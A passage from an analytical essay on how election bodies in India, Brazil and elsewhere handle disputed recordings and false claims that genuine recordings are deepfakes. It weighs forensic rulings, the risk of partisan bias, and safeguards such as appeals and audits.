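A dispute during the 2026 state election in West Bengal was harder to classify. On April 9, two weeks before voting began, the governing Trinamool Congress played a video at a press conference. It seemed to show Humayun Kabir, who had founded his own party after Trinamool suspended him, describing a deal to help the BJP by drawing Muslim voters away from Trinamool. The man in the video mentions a price of 10 billion rupees (a little over US$100 million) and an advance of 2 billion.

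Kabir said that the video was AI-generated and that Trinamool had made it for fear of losing Muslim votes. He dared the party to name the time and place of his supposed meetings with BJP leaders and threatened to sue. ThePrint's *Political row in Bengal over Humayun Kabir video* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, notes that the agency could not verify the footage. The BJP denied using unfair means and suggested that Kabir and Trinamool might have staged the affair together.

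Telangana Today reported that Kabir gave conflicting statements about whether the video was authentic, while Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister and Trinamool's leader, dismissed the claim that AI had made it. On April 17, six days before the first phase of voting, his side asked the Calcutta High Court for an investigation. Telangana Today's *Bengal polls* (2026) named Kabir as the applicant, but Hindusthan Samachar's *Humayun Kabir Moves Calcutta High Court Over Sting Video Row* attributed the petition to a founding member of his party.

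The petition is only weak evidence that the video was fake. A politician who knew it was real would risk exposure by asking a court to investigate, but that risk is small if the court is unlikely to finish before people vote.

*Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes*, an analysis Sarkar and Mittal wrote after the election, reports that later scrutiny suggested somebody had altered parts of the video with AI editing tools, while parts of the underlying footage appeared authentic. It names no examiner, and neither it nor the press reports mention an official ruling. The Indian government claimed to have dealt with more than 11,000 posts and links during the election through removals, clarifications, police complaints and rebuttals, but removing a post does not tell voters whether the man in it took money.

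If the mixture finding is right, a ruling of either "fake" or "genuine" would have misled people, because Kabir may have spoken some of the words and somebody may have added others. As with the hotel video of Cheng Wen-tsan in Taiwan, examiners would have needed to report on separate parts, in this case individual sentences. Voters mainly wanted to know whether the passages about the BJP and the money were original.

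The fastest way to check whether the recording was authentic was to get the original file, and Trinamool was best placed to supply it or say where it came from. When reporters asked who had shot the video, Firhad Hakim, a Trinamool minister, replied, "That is not important," but it is close to the most important fact for authentication. An election body can ask a party that releases a damaging recording for the original file and its source, and can publish whether the party complied. If the party has good reason to protect a source, it could give the file to examiners in confidence.

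Kabir won both of the seats he contested, according to Punjab Kesari's *Humayun Kabir moves Calcutta High Court against post-poll violence in Bengal*, but that doesn't show that his denial worked. His supporters may have believed him, believed the video and not cared, or voted on local matters. His excuse was plausible in general, because fakes did circulate in the campaign. For example, a BJP politician shared a video on April 28 that seemed to show the state's education minister taking a bribe. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, identified it as AI-made, although that video appeared after the first phase of voting.

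### When the public rejects real recordings

People other than politicians also call genuine recordings fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) studies disputed recordings from Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023.

A leaked recording captured the politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressing controversial views about Sudan's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol announced that rivals had made it with AI, but investigations showed that it was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's announcement and found that 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% believed it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and insiders' jokes. Others judged the claim by Ardol's reputation, and some thought he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

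The opposite happened with Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who commands the Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that he was dead, and they dismissed later recordings of him as AI fakes, a lookalike or even a robot. Rest of World reported that forensic analysis arranged by Witness found a May 2023 audio message very likely to be authentic. Yet in a survey of Sudanese people by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 47.4% of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti since the rumour thought it was not real or were unsure. A third of all respondents had felt happy when they heard the rumour.

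Mohamed attributes much of this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. Comments on a deepfake support this view. When an Israeli presenter shared a fake recording of the army's leader ordering attacks on civilians, 82.1% of 106 popular comments expressed distrust of the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. The most common reason was suspicion of the presenter. Some commenters accepted the fake as real and defended what the army's leader seemed to say.

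These comments are weak evidence of what most Sudanese think. They came only from X, people who comment are more vocal than those who don't, and Mohamed had to infer their beliefs from remarks that were often about something else. The survey is better evidence on Hemedti, though people who doubted the video may have suspected a body double rather than AI.

In the Sudanese cases, the people hardest to convince with a ruling of "genuine" would have been those who wanted the recording to be fake. Ardol's critics needed no ruling, because they already distrusted him. But many of those who doubted Hemedti's videos wanted him dead, and a laboratory report authenticating the videos would have been unwelcome evidence that he was alive. Beam Reports told Mohamed that people already accuse fact-checkers of bias. The state would not have been much more credible, since it was a party to the war and its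 national television had shared an AI-generated recording of Hemedti after it had been identified as fake.

Disbelief can have serious consequences even when the government is telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

### When a ruling can remove the excuse

The best argument for ruling on disputed recordings is that false denials work by leaving voters in doubt, which a well-supported finding of "genuine" can reduce. The American fact-check result weakly supports this. In the Tamil Nadu case, three teams using different methods agreed that the second clip was genuine, so examiners can sometimes reach such a finding.

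For the invented phone call, examiners might start by assuming that the clip is as likely to be real as fake. Suppose they run the illustrative detector from earlier, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and it does not flag the call. The chance that the clip is fake falls from 50% to 10%. Suppose the phone company then confirms that the two people had a call of the right length on the right evening. If that confirmation is 20 times as likely when the clip is genuine, the chance falls to about 0.6%, below the 5% limit suggested earlier for a ruling of "genuine". A forger who knew about a real call could still have made a fake to match it, so examiners should also ask the other person on the call for their phone.

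A ruling can refute a politician's false denial only if someone else can start the examination. Under Taiwan's law, only the person depicted can ask the police to examine a recording, and a politician who knows the recording is real has no reason to ask. An election body that wants to answer false denials needs to accept requests from journalists and opponents as well, or open a case itself when a candidate publicly calls a recording fake.

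Whether such rulings would deter lying depends on what happens to a politician who is caught. Suppose a denial saves a candidate 10 votes if nobody contradicts it, and officials rule the recording genuine before the vote in two cases out of three. If being caught only cancels that gain, she still gains about three votes on average by lying. If being caught also loses her 20 votes, she loses 10 on average. The American fact-check experiment suggests that being caught only cancels the gain, because support for politicians whose lies it exposed was about the same as for those who had kept silent. On that evidence, a ruling can reduce the average gain from lying without turning it into a loss. However, the participants were judging former politicians after a single lie, and voters in a real campaign might punish a candidate more severely.

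Grohmann and colleagues' results suggest another limit to official rulings. If only a sixth of the benefit of falsely calling a video a deepfake came from doubt about the video, proving it real would remove only that sixth, unless voters also punished the lie. No experiment has yet tested the effect of an official finding that a video is genuine after a false deepfake claim, and this is the experiment election bodies most need.

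### When a ruling can supply one

Politicians can quote an inconclusive finding in their defence, and the American text experiments suggest that this could work. In those experiments, the claim that nobody can know what is true earned support even when it came from a politician with an obvious interest in making it. A police statement that they could not determine whether a recording is genuine would lend more authority to a similar claim. No experiment has measured how much an official "undetermined" helps a politician who is lying, but Thiaga Rajan's reliance on technical analysis shows that politicians do use forensic language to defend themselves.

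Hiding inconclusive findings would not help, because journalists would learn of the examination and ask about it. If officials in Tamil Nadu had reported each result separately, they might have written: "We could not assess the first clip because of its poor sound. The second clip shows no sign of fabrication and matches the minister's voice. Nothing we found in the first clip casts doubt on the second." Reporters could then quote the rest if a candidate quoted only the first sentence.

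Wrongly ruling a real recording "fabricated" is worse, because it gives a guilty politician an official alibi, as the false warning on the real bribery video did. Wrongly certifying a fake as genuine would make an innocent candidate look guilty and her denials sound like lies. Examiners should therefore keep to the stricter standard of proof for "genuine", however little time remains before the vote.

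### Recordings that nobody has certified

Routine rulings might also lead voters to distrust any recording that lacks one. A candidate could then respond to any leak by truthfully saying that the commission has not authenticated it, which is easier than claiming the recording is a deepfake.

The evidence on this is indirect. General warnings about deepfakes make people doubt genuine videos, and Mohamed cites research in which games that teach people to spot manipulation increased their scepticism of everything more than they improved their judgment. But Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no such effect compared with an apology. In the German study, people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but they may have distrusted the media beforehand.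 All these experiments exposed people to one or two disputes, and none tested a whole campaign in which an official body issues rulings every few days.

Some distrust of uncertified recordings would be reasonable. Suppose half of 100 disputed recordings are genuine, and an official body has so far published only findings of "genuine". If it has certified 45 of the 50 genuine recordings, 50 of the remaining 55 are fake, so an uncertified recording has a 91% chance of being fake. If it has certified only 10, the chance is 56%. A missing certificate is therefore informative only when a good examiner has had enough time to reach a finding.

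The lack of an official ruling gives voters no reason to doubt the thousands of recordings that nobody has disputed. An election body can show which recordings are under examination by publishing a list of every one it has agreed to examine, with the start date and current result. A journalist can then check whether a leaked phone call is on the list. If it is not, and the candidate complains that officials have not certified it, the journalist can point out that nobody has asked them to and ask whether she will.

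## Keeping the ruling body out of party politics

A public list of cases also lets anyone count how often the rulings have helped each party. If the election body rules that the invented phone call is fake, the ruling helps the candidate, and her opponents may ask whether the body would have acted as fast for them.

Officials can favour a party through their rulings and through their choice of which recordings to examine. A government can capture the body by choosing its members, or by having it treat criticism of the government as false. Even an honest body that rules correctly can lose the trust of the losing side, whose voters may notice only that the rulings kept going against them. The studies of announcers suggest that a ruling persuades fewer of the people who distrust its source.

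India and Brazil are useful cases because their election bodies do far more than the British regulator, which declines to rule on candidates' rival claims.

### India's labels and three-hour rule

The Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, has made most of its deepfake policy through advisories to political parties. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) describes three. In May 2024, partway through a general election, the Commission told parties to remove offending synthetic material within three hours of being notified, but did not define what counted as notification. In January 2025, it told them to label synthetic campaign material. In October 2025, it required labels to cover at least 10% of the visible area and name whoever made the content, and told parties to keep records for it to inspect.

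The Commission applied the three-hour limit to platforms during the state elections of spring 2026. On April 19 it announced that it had identified and acted upon more than 11,000 posts and links since March 15 (IANS, 2026, *ECI Cracks Down on AI Election Content, Removes 11,000 Posts*). Only some of these were removed, and not all were deepfakes. The total included breaches of the campaign code, threats to public order and "false narratives against the polling process or machinery".

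The Commission can work quickly. Its complaints app received 323,099 reports in those five weeks, about 9,000 a day, and officials resolved 96% of them within 100 minutes. But the resolved complaints may include ones that officials dismissed, and neither figure is broken down by party, so these figures can't confirm or rule out favouritism.

Waghre explains why people suspect the Election Commission of India of partisanship. Opposition parties allege that its revisions of the electoral roll, first in Bihar and then in other states, favour the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally. In 2025 the Commission also ordered that polling-station video be destroyed 45 days after an election. At a press conference in August 2025, the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, responded to the allegations by saying that the Commission treats all parties as equals. He demanded that Rahul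 Gandhi, the opposition leader, either support his claims of vote theft with a signed affidavit within seven days or apologise to the nation. Waghre calls the Commission's response combative and thinks it further damaged its credibility.

The most relevant complaint concerns a case in which the Commission apparently did nothing. The night before Maharashtra voted in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked audio implicating a member of a rival party, among others, in a scam. The fact-checkers BoomLive and Logically Facts analysed the clips, and at least three appear to be AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.

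That doesn't prove favouritism. Perhaps nobody filed a formal complaint, or officials thought the evidence was too weak that night. But the Commission could have explained itself at any time in the following year, and its order to X to take down other posts in April 2024 shows that it can act. When a body doesn't publish its refusals or its reasons, the public can't tell whether it was being cautious or biased.

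### The government's own fact-checking unit

In April 2023 the Indian government amended its internet rules so that a unit of its own choosing could label posts about "any business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. A platform that left a labelled post up risked losing its protection from liability for what its users publish.

Kunal Kamra, a comedian who mocks politicians, and associations of journalists and publishers challenged India's rule providing for a government fact-checking unit in the Bombay High Court. The two judges hearing the case split in January 2024. In March, weeks before the general election began, the Supreme Court suspended the unit. In September a third High Court judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie by ruling against the government. He found the words "fake, false or misleading" vague in this context and held that the rule violated the constitution's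 guarantees of equality and free speech.

The case concerned a government unit, not the Election Commission, and it was about the truth of statements, a far broader question than the authenticity of recordings. A unit that could decide only whether a recording of a minister was authentic would have avoided much of the criticism about vagueness, but the government would still have been judging evidence about itself.

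The same conflict of interest arises when an election body acts against false claims about how it runs elections. The body holds the records, so it should be the one to announce that polling has not moved. But if it can also have posts removed for criticising its work, it is judging its own critics. A sensible division of powers would let it publish corrections about its work and leave removal orders to somebody else.

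### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and judges disputes about them. It has seven members: three Supreme Court justices, two judges from the next-highest court and two lawyers whom the president appoints from a list.

The powers of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) over false content grew sharply ten days before the 2022 presidential runoff, when it adopted Resolution 23.714. Platforms then had two hours to remove content the court had found false and harmful to the election's integrity, and one hour around election day. The court's president could extend a full-court decision to identical posts without a new case. The Supreme Court upheld the resolution. According to slides from TRE-MT, the electoral court of the state of Mato Grosso, judges may now also halt disinformation about the voting system without waiting for a complaint.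 They must follow the TSE's collective decisions on that subject.

In 2024 the TSE added rules on AI. The text published with its latest revisions (TSE, 2026) requires campaigns to state explicitly that they have fabricated or altered material and which technology they used. The rules ban outright any deepfake that helps or harms a candidate. An interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) justifies the ban partly on the grounds that a forged video can reach millions within minutes, while a judge's order takes longer.

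The 2026 rules go further by banning the publication of new synthetic content, of the kinds they cover, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The invented phone call, which appears 48 hours before the polls open, would fall within this window, and a judge would have to decide only whether AI made it, without weighing how many people might believe it.

The rules also provide for reversing the burden of proof in cases about irregular synthetic content. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, lists this as a risk. A candidate caught on a real recording could benefit, because proving that a recording is genuine usually takes the original file. Someone who received the clip from a frightened witness might be unable to produce that file, and a judge could then order real evidence removed two days before the vote.

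### What counts as a deepfake, by four votes to three

The court had to define "deepfake" while the campaign was under way. According to Richter's *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições* (2026), its judges met behind closed doors on August 18, 2026 and made no public statement afterwards. Jornal de Brasília reported in *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) that more than 50 pending cases depended on the definition.

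The test case involved a video that the Liberal Party (PL) showed at the convention where it nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president. In the video, an AI reproduction of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsed him. The coalition led by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party (PT) asked for an urgent order against the video.

On September 1 the court ruled that a deepfake must be realistic enough to pass for a real recording, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026). The court rejected the coalition's request by four votes to three and decided, by five to two, that the ban applies only to electoral advertising.

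Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, wrote the winning opinion, and André Mendonça joined him. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed both men to the Supreme Court, and the case concerned a video of Bolsonaro and affected his son's campaign. But they needed two more votes, which came from judges appointed by presidents from Lula's party, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain the ruling.

Still, the outcome depended on one vote, and a different panel could have banned the video. The judges had to decide how convincing a video must be and when an endorsement becomes advertising, but not whether the video was real, so this was not an authenticity ruling. Reasonable people disagree about the first two questions, and rulings on them are much easier to suspect of political bias than a ruling on whether a man spoke certain words.

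### The October campaign

Many of the court's decisions that autumn had nothing to do with authenticity. Maia (2026) reported in *TSE manda excluir posts sobre Flávio Bolsonaro e padroeira* that on September 30 the court ordered the deletion of some posts insinuating that Flávio Bolsonaro wanted to strip Our Lady of Aparecida of her title as Brazil's patron saint. It voted seven to none to keep one such post by the comedian Antonio Tabet. That same week, Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino allowed posts with that message to circulate.

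After the first round on October 4, the TSE issued orders against both sides. It had posts critical of Bolsonaro removed from the accounts of Lula, his wife and several members of Congress (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados*, 2026). On October 10, Nunes Marques suspended a Lula television advertisement about Bolsonaro's relationship with a former banker (Richter, *Kassio atende Flávio e suspende propaganda do PT que cita caso Master*, 2026). The court then barred Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, two of Bolsonaro's best-known online supporters, from reposting content it had removed (Morales, *Court Bars Nikolas and Marçal From Reposting*, 2026).

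Critics on the left focused on Nunes Marques. In June he had suspended an AtlasIntel poll that showed Bolsonaro losing six points in a runoff against Lula (The Brazilian Report, *Flávio Bolsonaro wanted a poll to vanish*, 2026). He had also added himself to the group of judges who receive advertising cases by lot, which made him eligible to hear the poll case, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Kassio repete Moraes e se inclui em grupo responsável por ações* (2026). An academic told Correio da Manhã (2026) that the suspension reinforced a perception of partisanship. By mid-October most of the court's judges saw their president as openly engaged in Bolsonaro's campaign, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Kassio quebra promessa de TSE autocontido* (2026). The columnist Reinaldo Azevedo wrote in *O Tribunal do Ofício Nada Santo de Kássio e Mendonça* (2026) that Nunes Marques and Mendonça had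 become campaign coordinators for the PL's candidate.

Critics on the right, by contrast, thought the electoral court favoured Lula. Ramalho (2026) argued in *TSE dá a Lula mais vitórias que derrotas na campanha contra Flávio*, an article in the conservative newspaper Gazeta do Povo, that Supreme Court justices close to Lula influenced allies on the electoral court, who gave him significant victories. Ramalho also accused the electoral court of censoring advertisements that linked Lula to organised crime.

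In defense of the system, TSE judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques argued in June for preventive rules because generative AI makes the court's work harder (Coutinho 2026, *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*). Nunes Marques was also following precedent, since Alexandre de Moraes had put himself in the same group of judges when he presided over the court in 2022.

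Criticism from both sides doesn't show that a court is neutral. Both sets of critics could be right about different judges, and then the result of a case would depend on which judge heard it. Parties would win and lose in roughly equal numbers, but each would have been treated unfairly in some of its cases.

### What voters made of it

Lula won the runoff on October 25. Bolsonaro refused to concede and announced that he would seek to annul the vote (Capoccia 2026, *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*). He complained mainly that a Supreme Court justice had kept polling stations open two extra hours because of transport problems, though his own campaign had asked for an extension because of heavy rain. Bolsonaro's party accepted the defeat, and Nunes Marques, whom the left had accused of working for Bolsonaro, publicly defended the result.

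In early November, 61% of Brazilians told the pollster Quaest that the election had been clean and fair, and 30% called it rigged, according to Jornal de Brasília's *61% dizem que eleições foram limpas e justas; 30%, fraudadas, aponta Quaest* (2026). Only 22% of independents called it rigged, while 61% called it clean and fair, so the share calling it rigged among people who lean towards one side or the other, taken together, must have been above 30%. Gilmar Mendes, another Supreme Court justice, dismissed the fraud claims by pointing to audits in every state and 179 foreign observers, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (2026).

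The poll measured trust in the election as a whole, so it can't show how much the rulings on online content contributed. It does suggest roughly how many people may reject anything the court announces. If three in ten listeners dismissed a ruling on the invented phone call because it came from the court, the share who believed the ruling would be close to the 70% in the earlier example, even if nobody doubted the evidence.

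### Why a neutral body may look biased

The best available count of Brazilian decisions by party comes from Lula's lawyers. Ramalho reports that they recorded 313 wins and 182 losses at the TSE between February and October 21, a 63% success rate. Coin tosses would almost never produce a gap that large. But a party to the cases did the counting, and the total covers all kinds of campaign disputes, most of which presumably had nothing to do with deepfakes. More importantly, Lula's lawyers may have brought better cases.

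Even an accurate count of authenticity rulings can make an impartial body look biased. Suppose forgers make 80 fakes of one party's candidates and 20 of the other's during a campaign, and the ruling body correctly exposes 90% of each. It will issue 72 rulings that help the first party and 18 that help the second. To make the totals equal, it would have to show bias against the first party by ignoring 54 fakes it had already identified.

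A small number of rulings can also produce an imbalance by chance. If deepfakes target both parties equally and the body makes ten rulings, the split will be seven to three or more uneven about a third of the time.

Success rates are fairer than totals, but they can also mislead. Suppose one party files 100 complaints, 60 of them about actual fakes, and a more careful party files 40, 36 of them about actual fakes. A body that never makes a mistake will uphold 60% of the first party's complaints and 90% of the second's. The first party will have more wins and the second a higher success rate, so each can cite a statistic that seems to show the body favours the other.

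A count of rulings also doesn't show whether the body rules faster on one party's fakes than on the other's. The totals may look balanced even if the body takes three hours to rule on one party's fakes and 12 on the other's. If a fake's views have a six-hour half-life, 71% of them would still be to come after three hours, but only 25% after 12.

Detecting bias requires comparing similar cases. The useful records are the evidence submitted with each complaint, the clip's reach at the time, the hours until a ruling, and the outcome. If officials reviewed a clip of one party's candidate that had 5,000 views but refused to review a clip of the other party's candidate that had 50,000 views and equally good evidence, they need to explain why.

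### Narrower designs

Other legislatures have tried to limit what officials can judge. In 2024 Singapore banned online election advertising that realistically depicts a candidate saying or doing something they did not, from the day the government calls the election until the polls close. A candidate can ask the Returning Officer to act, but must declare that the depiction is false. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can be fined or lose their seat. These penalties are a good response to the liar's dividend because they make it risky for a politician to call a real recording fake.

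Singapore's law on manipulated content covers only depictions of candidates, but the Elections Department, which controls it, is part of the Prime Minister's Office. A synthetic witness accusing a candidate of a crime would fall outside the law. The authorities also have powers under separate rules on foreign election advertising, which they used during the 2025 general election campaign to order Meta to block posts by foreigners.

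In 2026, Alberta introduced powers to fine people over election deepfakes. Investigators must identify an offender before anyone can be fined, which may take weeks, so fines can deter a campaign that wants to protect its reputation but will seldom help voters before polling day.

New South Wales chose a ban. Australian courts can strike down such a law under the implied freedom of political communication, which the High Court derives from the constitution. A law that burdens political speech must serve a legitimate purpose by proportionate means. A ban on realistic fakes of candidates has a good chance of meeting that test because it targets a specific deception. In 1995 South Australia's highest court upheld a wider law against misleading statements of fact in election advertising. A ban that also caught obvious satire would be harder to defend.

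American courts have been the least tolerant of laws against election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two California laws passed in 2024. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that prohibited deceptive election deepfakes, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and he struck it down in August 2025. He also rejected the companion law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post.

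Mendez held that the state could have relied on counter-speech, answering the fake instead of prohibiting it. An official announcement that a recording is fake is counter-speech, so an American election office that publishes findings and orders nothing removed is on much safer legal ground than one that enforces a ban.

### What each safeguard costs in speed

As the half-life figures showed, delay does the most harm in the first hours after a clip appears. The delays below are rough estimates for a body that has prepared in advance.

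| Safeguard | Delay before the first ruling | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remit limited to whether a recording is genuine | None, and it saves time | Much misleading material goes unanswered |
| Published reasons and evidence | Up to an hour for a short version | Forgers learn some of the methods |
| Cross-party appointment | None if a duty officer rules, hours if members vote | Deadlock and empty seats |
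| Right of reply | None if the reply follows, an hour or two if officials wait for it | A liar gets official space |
| Rapid appeal | None if the ruling stands in the meantime | Judges must be on call |
| Audit of cases taken and refused | Minutes of record-keeping | Staff and money after the vote |

#### Remit

The simplest way to keep the ruling body out of party politics is to have it decide only whether a recording is genuine. It could then quickly refuse most disputes like those in Brazil, where judges had to consider what a presidential candidate thought about a saint and whether an advertisement could link his opponent to criminals. By October 21, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) had received at least 804 cases, more than double the number at the same point in 2022, according to *Disputa entre Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro leva TSE a recorde de ações* (2026), in which the Russian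 state outlet Sputnik Brasil relays Brazilian press reports.

#### Reasons and evidence

In Brazil, the need for speed conflicts with the need for evidence more directly than the removal deadlines suggest. In the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), a case that Lula's coalition brought against Meta's Brazilian subsidiary, Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze explained that the fast procedure for advertising complaints leaves no room for forensic examination. Complainants must supply the proof themselves. That works when an advertisement is missing a label, but for the invented phone call, the candidate's lawyers would have to supply the expert report, and a rich campaign can buy a better report at short notice than a town councillor can.

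An independent laboratory on call would remove that advantage. The first ruling could then give the finding and the main reason for it in a few sentences, and the full report could follow within a day. The examiners should withhold only details of method, because the losing side may not trust a ruling that leaves out its main evidence.

#### Appointment

Giving the opposition a seat on the panel that appoints a ruling body may achieve little. Under a 2023 law in India, the prime minister, a minister he chooses and the leader of the opposition select the election commissioners, so the government has two of the three votes. Requiring the opposition's consent would be fairer, but either side could then block appointments. No party may hold more than three of the six seats on the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law and needs four votes to act. In 2025 it had too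 many empty seats to make enforcement decisions.

The speed of a ruling depends less on who appoints the members than on whether they all have to vote. If a body has three members and each has an 80% chance of answering the phone within an hour, all three will be available in only 51% of cases, but at least two will be in 90%. Majority voting is therefore far quicker than unanimity. It is quicker still if a career official issues provisional notices and the members confirm or withdraw them in the morning.

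#### Right of reply

In Brazil, a right of reply gives a candidate advertising time to answer a false attack. During the 2022 runoff, the electoral court (TSE) awarded Lula 24 slots to answer false content that Jair Bolsonaro's campaign had broadcast 116 times, according to Brasil de Fato. The court first announced 164 slots, then corrected the number. The false advertisements aired between October 11 and 17, and the first decision came on October 19, so some viewers waited more than a week for an answer.

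An authenticity ruling needs a faster procedure. Whoever published the recording could have an hour to send the original file while examiners work, which adds no delay if the examination would take that long anyway. Officials would then publish the ruling, with space beside it for a written reply. The reply may be dishonest, so officials should publish it as the party's own statement and answer any factual claim in it.

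#### Appeal

Brazil's removal orders of October took effect at once, and the full court reviewed them afterwards. This allows fast action, but it works only if the review is quick and involves different people. Earlier that month, a single judge annulled the votes for a Senate candidate, Deltan Dallagnol, and another judge, Nunes Marques, restored them on election day, as Ramalho describes. Three weeks later, the full court had still not given its final decision. The losing side has little reason to trust an appeal from one controversial judge to another.

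If a clip appears 48 hours before the polls open, the body could rule in the twelfth hour, allow six hours for filing an appeal and give three judges 12 more to decide it. A reversal in the thirtieth hour would leave 18 hours to correct the mistake. If the body ruled only 12 hours before the vote, no appeal would finish in time, so it should demand stronger evidence before announcing anything beyond a provisional notice.

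Appeals also don't make platforms comply. On November 10, 16 days after the runoff, the TSE fined Meta about US$1.3 million for missing its deadlines, according to Vargas (2026), in *Brazil Court Fines Meta US$1.3 Million*.

#### Audit

An audit after the election comes too late to help any candidate, but it is the only safeguard here that would have revealed anything about the Maharashtra audio. The auditors need the refused cases as well as the published ones, with the complainant's party, the times and the reasons. They can check a sample instead of every case. If officials had wrongly refused 10% of one party's complaints, a random sample of 30 of that party's refusals would include at least one of those mistakes 96% of the time, though the auditors would still have to recognise it.

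One mistake doesn't prove bias, so the auditors would review the same number of refused requests from each party and compare the errors. Each party could nominate an auditor before the campaign, when neither knows which will have more reason to complain. The body should commit in advance to publishing the auditors' report, including any finding that it was slower to respond to one side.
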